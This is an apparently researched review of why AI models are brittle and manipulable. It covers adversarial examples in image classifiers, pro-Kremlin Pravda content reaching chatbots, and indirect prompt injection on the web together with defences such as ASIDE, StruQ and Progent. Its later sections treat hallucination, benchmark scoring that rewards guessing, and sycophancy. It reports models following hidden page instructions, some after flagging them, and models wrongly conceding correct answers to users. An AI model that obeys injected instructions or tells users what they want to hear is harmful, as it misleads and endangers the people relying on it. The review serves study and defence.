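They also repeated the experiment with images that keep only robust features, and the result was much weaker than the original experiment suggests. Under an attack with the 8/255 limit, a classifier trained on those images in the ordinary way was right 2.0% of the time, while one trained on the original images with a robust objective was right 61.6% of the time. Their measurements suggest that the supposedly robust images still contained fragile features. So far, changing the training images has improved robustness much less than changing the training objective.

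### Wrong labels

Errors in the data can still make the problem worse. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved that wrong labels guarantee vulnerability under certain conditions. There are two classes, and each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The classifier fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. N is the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all possible inputs. If the number of training examples m satisfies

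m ≥ (8N ÷ η) × log(2N ÷ δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker can make the classifier fail on at least a quarter of new inputs by changing each by no more than ρ. (Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, not a change to an image.)

The proof covers the space of inputs with balls of radius ρ/2, so any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart. Given enough training examples, every ball that holds a reasonable share of the data will contain a mislabelled example, and the classifier will have fitted its wrong label. An attacker can therefore take a correctly classified input in that ball, move it by at most ρ to the mislabelled point, and get the wrong answer. The result holds for any architecture and any training method that fits all the labels.

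The number of training examples the theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, that number would be hundreds of digits long. In experiments, random label errors made networks much more vulnerable to small deliberate changes with only 50,000 MNIST images, so the theorem can't explain the observed effect.

Paleka and Sanyal also proved that nobody can improve the result much without further assumptions. They constructed a case in which a classifier fits an exponentially large number of noisy labels and stays robust, because it confines each wrong label to a tiny region of its own. They suspect that real networks can't isolate errors this well and let each one affect a wider area, which is plausible but unproven.

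Random labelling errors do at least half as much damage as the most harmful errors anyone could plant, if the attacker may make changes twice as large and the training set is somewhat bigger. Human errors did less harm than the same share of random ones when networks were trained on two image datasets that people had relabelled. About 9% of the labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and 40% in CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

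A likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few similar images near them. Labels taken automatically from web pages might be worse, since a mismatched caption can appear beside an ordinary photograph, but these experiments did not include any such labels. The theorem also wouldn't apply to a model that trains on a huge dataset for only one or two passes and doesn't fit every label. In carefully labelled datasets, wrong labels seem to contribute only slightly to a weakness that exists without them.

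### Fragile networks where robust ones exist

In the invented dataset, a robust classifier had to give up some accuracy. Sometimes a network could be both accurate and robust, but ordinary training still produces a fragile one. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved this for a simple case, in which a two-layer network is trained by gradient descent with extremely small steps on points that lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the origin.

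One of their examples shows the mechanism. Suppose that inputs have 10,000 dimensions and that there are 10,000 training examples, each lying 100 units along its own axis. Half belong to each class. Two networks can both classify every example correctly, using one neuron per example:

- In the robust network, each neuron stays inactive until the input moves at least halfway towards that neuron's example. An attacker has to change an input by at least 50 units to change the answer.
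- In the fragile network, the neurons have half the weight and no such threshold. On any training example, all the other neurons are on the verge of becoming active. A small push towards all 5,000 examples of the opposite class activates 5,000 neurons at once, and a total change of about 2.8 units reverses the answer.

Gradient training leans towards the fragile design because its weights are smaller. With the usual loss functions for classification, training that continues long enough moves towards networks that meet the standard mathematical conditions for solving this problem:

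minimise the sum of the squared weights, with every training example classified correctly by a margin of at least 1

This tendency is an example of implicit bias, a preference that comes from the training method rather than from the objective. Researchers often credit implicit bias with helping networks do well on new data, but Vardi and colleagues show that it can also make them fragile. In their setting, adding one small change to examples of one class and subtracting it from examples of the other reverses the network's answer on every training example, and making the network wider doesn't help.

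The proof covers only training sets that are small relative to the number of dimensions. When the examples are exactly perpendicular, it holds for about a third as many examples as there are dimensions, and when they are placed randomly, that limit grows roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions. It also covers only attacks on the training examples, not on new ones. In experiments on random data, however, the same kind of change still worked on at least 92% of examples when there were many more examples than dimensions.

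*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes two of these limits. The data comes in k clusters, each belonging to one class, and the training set can be much larger than the number of dimensions d. The trained network classifies nearly all new points correctly, but an attacker can reverse its answers with a change of roughly √(d/k), even though a robust network exists that withstands changes of up to √d/8. The gap between the two is large when there are many clusters. The cluster centres still have to be nearly perpendicular and fairly few, and the network still has only two layers, so this setting is much simpler than a modern image classifier.

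Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with a simple method that copies the label of the nearest training example. When the clusters are tight, this method is also accurate, and unlike the network, it is robust. Both use the same data, so the network's fragility must come from the way it learns.

More detailed labels can nevertheless fix this. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, in a similar setting, each neuron learns an average of all the clusters in a class, which makes it sensitive to small changes in many directions. This is much the same problem as averaging 10,000 weak features. When the training labels named the cluster instead of just the class, each neuron learned a single cluster and the network became about as robust as possible.

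They then tried this on real images. They divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five and trained one network to name the group and another to name the exact class. The network that had learned the exact classes was more robust at naming the group. A similar test on MNIST had the same result.

The less detailed labels in these experiments were all correct, but they left out information that would have led training to a better solution. This is closer to narrow coverage than to error, and it is one of the few cases in which a developer could reduce adversarial vulnerability by improving the data. Detailed labels do not guarantee robustness, though. Li and colleagues constructed a fragile network that also fits the detailed labels, so the improvement depends partly on which solution gradient descent finds.

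### Overlapping features

Another explanation is superposition, the name for the overlap, described earlier, that arises when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

Suppose that feature i has strength aᵢ and that vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. When a later part of the network reads feature j, it gets

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

When a classifier's features overlap, activating one can interfere with another. This interference tends to stay small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature, so that their effects add up.

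*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in a tiny network that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network packed in more features when each one appeared less often in the data, and the more it packed in, the easier it generally was to attack. Training the network to resist attacks reduced this packing, which is known as superposition.

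Gorton and Lewis also found signs that superposition, the overlap between features inside a network, is linked to vulnerability to attacks in ResNet-18, an image classifier. Researchers can't measure superposition directly in such a network, so they measured how accurately a second network could break its internal activity down into separate features. The breakdown was more accurate for versions trained to resist attacks, which suggests that their features overlapped less. But nobody knows how to change superposition in a real classifier without changing anything else, so they could not test whether reducing it makes the classifier more robust.

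In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence. When they forced a network to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes, the classes' representations overlapped. They calculated the best possible attack from these overlaps alone, and a standard search found attacks with a similarity to it of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. When they gave the network one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

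The data still shaped the overlaps in these experiments. Networks with different seeds arranged their features differently when the inputs were unrelated to each other, and an attack on one network worked on another only 5% of the time. When the inputs were correlated in a pattern that covered all the classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically and attacks transferred 98% of the time. This is another explanation for why some attacks work on many models, and it doesn't require fragile features in the data.

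The account is less complete for real images. Stevinson and colleagues squeezed the last stage of a vision transformer into a few dimensions and trained it on CIFAR-10. With two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted well how an attack would affect the other classes (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. They therefore claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. A classifier that averages weak features in the invented dataset is fragile without any compression, which supports their caution.

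Stevinson and colleagues also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues, who treat fragility as a property of the feature in the data. Stevinson and colleagues think it depends on how the network represents the feature, so the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with others.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026), a short paper, tries to connect the two accounts. Elimadi used the same tiny network as Gorton and Lewis but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. Networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly those 70 in all four settings tested, whereas ordinary training kept all 100 in two of them. On this account, robust training discards fragile features, so the network has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

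The idea fits both sets of results, but this was an easy test. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the size of the attack depended on the average size of the whole input, so the attack could easily swamp a weak feature. The network was also reconstructing its input rather than classifying it. We don't yet know whether the same thing happens in a classifier trained on photographs, where nobody knows in advance which features are fragile.

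### Training on attacked images

The most widely used defence, adversarial training, keeps the images and labels and changes the objective. With L as the error on one image, the two objectives are:

- Ordinary training minimises the average of L(x, y).
- Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest L(x + δ, y) that any allowed change δ can produce.

Before each update, the developer attacks the current version of the network, then adjusts the weights to reduce its error on the attacked images, using their original labels. In the invented dataset, with changes of up to 0.06 allowed, every attack makes the weak features point to the wrong class. The best classifier under this objective ignores them and uses the strong feature, so it is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

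Crawford and colleagues reported 61.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, whereas ordinary training leaves a classifier with almost no resistance to such attacks. The images, labels and type of network can stay the same, so this is very good evidence that the training objective matters. Adversarial training also gave strong protection against attacks that exploit the blind spots of individual models. It mostly failed once attackers could change images enough to alter the patterns that the robust classifier itself relied on, which on CIFAR-10 meant allowing changes of up to about 32/255.

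In adversarial training, the network trains on images it would otherwise never see, so it is also partly true that the fault is the dataset's narrow coverage. But a developer could not collect these images by scraping more of the web or curating it better. The attacked images depend on the network's current weights, so the developer has to generate new ones as training goes on.

The method takes a lot of computation, since an attack with ten steps adds ten passes through the network to every update. It also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and the competing explanations have different implications for whether this loss is avoidable. In the invented dataset it is unavoidable, because the fragile features carry information that the strong one lacks. Gorton and Lewis expect a similar trade-off if superposition is the main cause, since a network with less overlap can store fewer features.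 But the networks that Vardi, Frei and their colleagues studied could have been robust without losing accuracy, and Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset on which robust training finds a perfect classifier that ordinary training misses. Real photographs may well contain a mixture of these cases.

The protection is also narrow, because the developer has to decide in advance which changes to defend against. A classifier that resists artificial changes may still fail on a new set of ordinary photographs, as the tests of natural distribution shift suggested.

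## False claims and hidden instructions read at the time of use

Web text can mislead a model after training as well as during it. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and agents read pages as they work. The model may repeat a false claim from a page or follow an instruction hidden in it. Removing every error from the training data would not remove this risk, because the model would still read the live web.

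### Training data or live search

When a chatbot makes a false claim, it may have learned the claim in training or read it just before answering, and the answer could look the same either way. The simplest test is to ask again with web search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from the search. If it stays, the model either learned it in training or made it up, perhaps because the question implied it was true.

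Dates can also show that a false claim didn't come from training data, because a model can't have learned a story that first appeared after its developer finished collecting that data. Citations are weaker evidence. A link shows that the chatbot found a page, but it may have cited the page while rejecting its claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers.

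If a pretrained model's weights are public, researchers can test its memory of an article by giving it the opening and checking whether it writes the rest. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, reports such a test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023. The researchers gave it the first sentence of a January 2023 article in which the Russian state outlet RT promoted a Kremlin falsehood about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the page at least 17 times that year.

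This is strong evidence that propaganda reached a real training set, but weaker evidence about what a chatbot would tell people. A model that can continue an article will not necessarily endorse it when someone asks whether it is true. The same model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. That result is hard to interpret, because Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have learned from them without memorising the wording.

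### The Pravda dispute

The main dispute over false claims concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has very few human readers. Several research groups suspect that it exists mainly to influence AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audited ten chatbots in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It chose 15 false claims that Pravda had spread and asked about each with three prompts: one that was neutral, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that deliberately tried to produce misinformation. A few weeks after NewsGuard published its results, Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test with 13 yes-or-no questions. They asked four chatbots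 each question four times in each of two countries.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to Pravda | 12.4% | 8.2% |

Chatbots linked to Pravda at fairly similar rates in the two audits but repeated the false claims at very different rates. The wording of the questions is a likely reason. NewsGuard asked, for example, why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Ukraine's president had banned it. NewsGuard's report may also have helped the chatbots in the later test, because by then a search could find a page refuting the claims. In an informal retest by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of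 NewsGuard's claims and linked to fact-checks.

Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules don't quite support this, since they put refutations in a separate category, but they do count a claim as repeated if the chatbot added only a warning to be cautious. A stronger criticism is that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or separate results for the three prompt styles. If most of the repetitions came from prompts that asked for misinformation, 33.6% would be a poor estimate of how often chatbots repeat false claims to ordinary users.

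Neither audit shows that Pravda caused the false answers. In NewsGuard's audit, 151 responses repeated a false claim, but only 56 of all the responses linked to a Pravda story containing one, so at least 95 of the repetitions had no such link. Some lacked a link because two of the chatbots never cite sources. But Pravda mostly copies its material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so a chatbot could also have found the same claims elsewhere.

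Alyukov and colleagues prefer a different explanation, which they call a data void. When reliable outlets haven't covered an obscure topic, a search may return little except propaganda. All 34 links to Pravda in their study were in responses to NewsGuard's prompts or to questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. None of the 96 responses to questions about widely debunked claims linked to Pravda. Only four responses used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

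They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions. But flooding the web should work best where there is little competing text, so grooming and data voids should produce much the same pattern. They reply that Pravda copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish and doesn't seem to aim at obscure topics. This is a reasonable argument about the network's intentions, but it matters less for the effect, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids even if it doesn't target them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target such voids on purpose.

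Live search is the more likely route for most of these answers. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published the results on 6 March. No developer could have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in two weeks. DFRLab also found that Common Crawl held only 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024, though developers may have had other copies. The later study doesn't show which route produced its answers, because Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as they explain in an appendix.

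False claims in training data may matter more in future. By November 2025, Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages. DFRLab predicts that these will almost certainly skew later models' answers on Russian foreign policy, and cites the experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor. But changing how a model describes a war that thousands of other pages cover is probably much harder than planting a response to a rare trigger. As with the false medical articles, the risk is likely greatest for claims that few reliable sources address.

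In both routes, the lack of reliable coverage seems to matter at least as much as the false pages. A developer can block known Pravda sites from a search tool, but the chatbot will then need to either use a better source or tell the user that it has no reliable answer.

### Hidden instructions on the public web

A hidden instruction can change what a model does as well as what it treats as true. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how common such instructions are by searching 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 typical phrases and reviewing the matches. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two services that scan for internet-connected servers supplied another 3,312 cases,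 for a total of 15,387.

The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only known English phrases in text. It would have missed instructions inside pictures, as well as pages that show different content to AI systems.

Website operators had placed 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl on their own sites, and ordinary users' comments accounted for only 1.8%. About 4,000 of the 15,387 cases were meant to stop AI companies from using a site's content, about 3,000 to expose automated visitors, such as software that applies for jobs, and roughly 1,500 to make an AI system favour a product, page or person. People visiting the sites would not have seen 87% of the instructions.

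The researchers then took 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They gave each model each page in four formats, from plain text to the full response sent by the server, and checked all 5,200 outputs by hand.

| Models | Runs | Followed the hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 4.2% |
| Medium open models (8 to 70 billion) | 2,000 | 0.6% |
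| Large open models (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 1.2% |
| Closed models (GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini) | 800 | 0.6% |

The page's format mattered as well as the model's size. When given plain text, small models followed 8.0% of the instructions, and the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that models can tell from the page's code that an instruction was hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like ordinary content. In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

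These rates probably understate the danger. When models received the page's code or the full server response, more than a fifth of runs failed, often because the page was too long. Many instructions were in places that plain text leaves out, such as the technical headers that accompany a page, so in some runs the model may never have seen them. The instructions were also crude, as many asked for nonsense and 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. An instruction designed for a particular agent could work more often. The test also did not include agents with tools, which could do more damage than a bad summary.

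Google scanned several versions of Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that malicious instructions had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the purpose of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, a small number of instructions designed to steal data, and some meant to delete files. Most seemed to be individual site owners' experiments that did not use the more advanced techniques security researchers have published.

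Google gave no absolute numbers, so the 32% could be a few extra cases or thousands. If Google counted pages, one large site could account for much of the increase. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 1,463 pages that belonged to only two sites. Both scans show that people are trying this on the open web, but neither shows how often they succeed against real users.

### One stream of tokens

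Prompt injection is possible because a standard language model receives its instructions and the material it should process in the same form. Suppose a developer tells a model to summarise a web page. The software joins the instruction and the page into one sequence of tokens, and the network looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The word "delete" gets the same vector whether the developer wrote it or a stranger put it on the page.

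As the network processes the sequence, it updates its state at each position by drawing on the tokens before it:

update = the sum of aⱼ × vⱼ over the developer's tokens + the sum of aⱼ × vⱼ over the page's tokens

Here vⱼ is the information taken from token j and aⱼ is its weight. The page has to contribute for the model to summarise it, but nothing in this calculation prevents the page from also influencing what the model does.

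Developers usually put markers around the page or add a sentence explaining which text is the page and which is instructions. The model has to learn to follow these signals, and an attacker may be able to imitate them. Databases had a similar weakness until programmers began fixing the structure of a command before inserting a user's text. The same solution doesn't work for natural language because it has no strict grammar.

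Web-scraped data plays an indirect part here. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer could give the network separate vectors for instructions and other material, but would need a large amount of text in which every token had a label for its role. Ordinary web text has no such labels, and removing false or abusive pages would not add them.

### Marking the difference inside the network

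ASIDE gets around the gap by keeping the existing vectors and rotating those for tokens in the material by 90 degrees. It splits each of these vectors into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The network can then distinguish the two kinds of token from the start. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no weights. The surrounding software selects which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't change a token's role through what they write on the page.

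Zverev and colleagues applied this to six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on about 52,000 ordinary tasks with no attacks. For comparison, they fine-tuned standard versions of the same models on the same tasks, using markers and a written explanation to separate the two parts. The table shows how often hidden instructions succeeded, averaged across the six models.

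| Test | Standard network | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar kinds of input | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, less familiar kinds of input | 45% | 36% |

The researchers also measured how well each model separated its instructions from its material. They placed an unrelated request in either the instructions or the material, and gave a high score to models that obeyed it only when it appeared in the instructions. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in the models' usefulness on most measures.

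A further experiment showed that the rotation itself helps the model resist injected requests. In a trained ASIDE model, the researchers gave the injected request the unrotated vectors that mark an instruction and left the rest of the material rotated. The identically worded request then succeeded almost twice as often.

These results are very good evidence that architecture contributes to manipulability, because the training examples were the same for both designs. The size of the benefit is less certain. It varied between models, and in two of the 24 comparisons behind the table, the average attack success rate rose by more than two percentage points. On the test where ASIDE did best, about one attack in 20 still succeeded. The tests also used fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the new design, and the method works only in software that identifies in advance which text is an instruction.

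### What the impossibility argument rules out

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no standard model can guarantee perfect protection. They require a model's important decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, to stay the same when someone rewrites untrusted text without changing its meaning. Their main argument has three assumptions:

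- Untrusted text enters the calculation that produces these decisions.
- The model can judge where text came from only by using internal representations that trusted and untrusted text share.
- People can express the same meaning in a practically unlimited number of ways, and the model has learned consistent behaviour from a finite number of examples.

From the second assumption, they derive a limit on how accurately any method can tell trusted from untrusted text. If both kinds are equally common, then

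lowest possible error rate = ½ × (1 − D)

D measures how different the two sets of representations are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Any overlap makes some errors unavoidable, so the model can't perfectly filter out untrusted content. It has to rely on its training, and good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on a new wording.

The conclusion follows if it means only that training can't provide a guarantee. Pant and colleagues sometimes go further and call perfect prevention impossible, but their argument doesn't show this, since a model that refused every request would meet their requirement exactly, even though it would be useless. The requirement also differs from resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every hidden instruction, however an attacker worded it, would be perfectly consistent but insecure.

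The argument also doesn't establish how often a model fails. If D were 0.9998, the lowest possible error rate would be 0.01%. If D were 0.5, it would be 25%. Both values rule out a perfect model, but the best possible model would be far more reliable in the first case. These error rates measure how often a model mistakes where text came from, not how often attacks succeed.

The experiments confirm that the two questions are separate. When Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two standard models, both refused every harmful request, though the attacks changed the length and wording of some answers. Their paper lists ASIDE as an example of the separation that its impossibility argument requires. Yet on the BIPIA code tasks, the ASIDE version of Llama 2 13B followed 17.3% of hidden instructions, while the standard version of Qwen3 8B, which the impossibility argument covers, followed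 5.9%.

### Training, persistence and outside controls

Developers can also train a standard model on examples of which instructions to obey and which to ignore. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such methods. The original papers on two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, reported attack success rates near zero. These results support the view that the right training data can greatly reduce the problem without a new architecture.

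The protection was much weaker when attackers designed their text to defeat it. These attacks succeeded 80–100% of the time against StruQ and 46–88% of the time against SecAlign, depending on the test. Another team attacked twelve published defences, including some that use separate detectors, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Some of these attackers had access to the model's weights, which they would not have with a closed model, but people attacking by hand also succeeded.

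According to Narisetty and colleagues, Anthropic reported that adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a widely used commercial model, succeeded much more often with repeated attempts: 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Anthropic has since released newer models, so current rates may be quite different.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The actual figure was 63.0%, which suggests that some targets were much harder to attack than others. Narisetty and colleagues say the failure rate climbs towards certainty, but these figures don't show that. Even so, a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection if an attacker can publish many versions of an instruction or wait for many agents to read it.

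Developers can check each action before it takes effect, rather than rely on the model alone. An email assistant might be allowed to read messages but not to forward them to a new address, even if a message told it to. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, with a 7-billion-parameter model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack, designed with Progent in mind, succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tested only one kind of adaptive attack on one small model, so a more determined attacker might do better.

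Attacks became far less successful in this test even though the model, its training data and its architecture stayed the same. How easily someone can manipulate an AI system therefore depends partly on what the surrounding software lets it do. Such controls are less useful against false claims, because a program that blocks an unauthorised payment can't check whether a news summary is true.

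## Training objectives and rewards as a cause

Training can lead a model to make false statements and make it easier to steer, even if a developer keeps only the true and harmless pages from a crawl. The model is first trained to predict text as accurately as possible, and later to earn as much reward as possible. Both goals can have these effects.

### False statements from true text

Language models sometimes confidently state invented facts, such as a person's birthday, which researchers call hallucination. Hallucination is a good test of whether false output comes from false data, though it is neither brittleness nor manipulability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that pretraining should lead to such errors even if the training text contains none.

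Their proof compares writing valid statements with judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the error-free training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E possible errors, the model counts as accepting a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/E. With V as the number of valid statements, the result is

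share of the model's own statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × (share of test statements it misjudges) − V/E − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but a model that accepts an error gives it a probability above 1/E, so it writes that error at least twice as often as the test presents it. The model can also misclassify a valid statement by giving it too little probability. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cut-off the same total probability as they have in real text. The valid statements can contribute at most V/E to that total, so the rest goes to errors.

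A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A perfectly calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test will answer at least 19.5% of such questions wrongly (2 × 10% − 2/364).

Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its prediction error.

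### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help it work out another. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the share of mentions that concern a fact appearing only once in the training text. They build on an estimate by Alan Turing, which implies that if 20% of the birthday mentions in a sample are about people who appear only once, about 20% of further mentions would be about people missing from the sample.

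With N as the number of mentions and s as the share that appear once, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If a text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those mentions are about people mentioned only once, a perfectly calibrated model would get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong (20% − 0.5% − 1.5%). This assumes people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them. The researchers also describe a calibrated method that would get only about 20% wrong, so the bound is close to the best possible.

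*Innovation* (2026) gives a related bound that doesn't assume calibration. If at most one in 10,000 of the statements a model hasn't seen is true, and no pattern distinguishes the true ones from the false, then with 99% probability at least 99% of the new statements it produces will be false. A model can avoid this only by producing few new statements.

Narrow coverage contributes to these errors, since a model would probably know a birthday it had read many times. But no crawl can contain every fact often enough for a model to learn it, and the prediction objective encourages the model to fill the gaps with plausible guesses. The 2025 proof holds even if the training text contains plenty of "I don't know" answers. It applies only to pretrained models, though. A program that looked up birthdays in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never invent one, but it would be a badly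 calibrated model of text.

Architecture can cause errors too. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

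The paper also lists errors in the training data as a cause, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and predicts that realistic data will raise error rates above its bounds. Bad data can therefore be part of the explanation, but the paper shows that clean text alone would not prevent errors.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests developers use to compare models mostly discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If benchmarks deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's average score only when it was more than 75% sure.

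*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who cared about the headline accuracy score would leave it out. When the question specified a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

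Telling the models the scoring rules did not make them cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

This is good evidence that common benchmarks penalise caution, but weaker evidence that they are the reason hallucination persists, because nobody trained two otherwise identical models for different scoring rules. Another reason may be that developers have found it hard to teach models to recognise what they don't know.

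### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, lets people without technical skill manipulate a model just by stating a belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

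Sharma and colleagues suspected that the ratings used in post-training make models more likely to agree with users. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, then train a preference model to predict those choices and use its score as the reward. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features and calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although the raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points.

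Another of their experiments changed only the standard for choosing an answer. For each of a set of common misconceptions, they collected 4,096 answers from a model told to agree with the user, then picked the best one by each standard. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model behind Claude 2 picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have had to pick one about 25% of the time. Since the candidate answers were the same, the difference comes entirely from the reward. However, when the model was not told to agree, choosing answers with Claude 2's preference model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured.

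Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reward training began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed this up in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the three models' average sycophancy score on each test.

| Test | After pretraining | After instruction examples | After preference training | Final model |
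|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters the user or avoids challenging them when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, on the opinion test for OLMo 3, and it came from a further training stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

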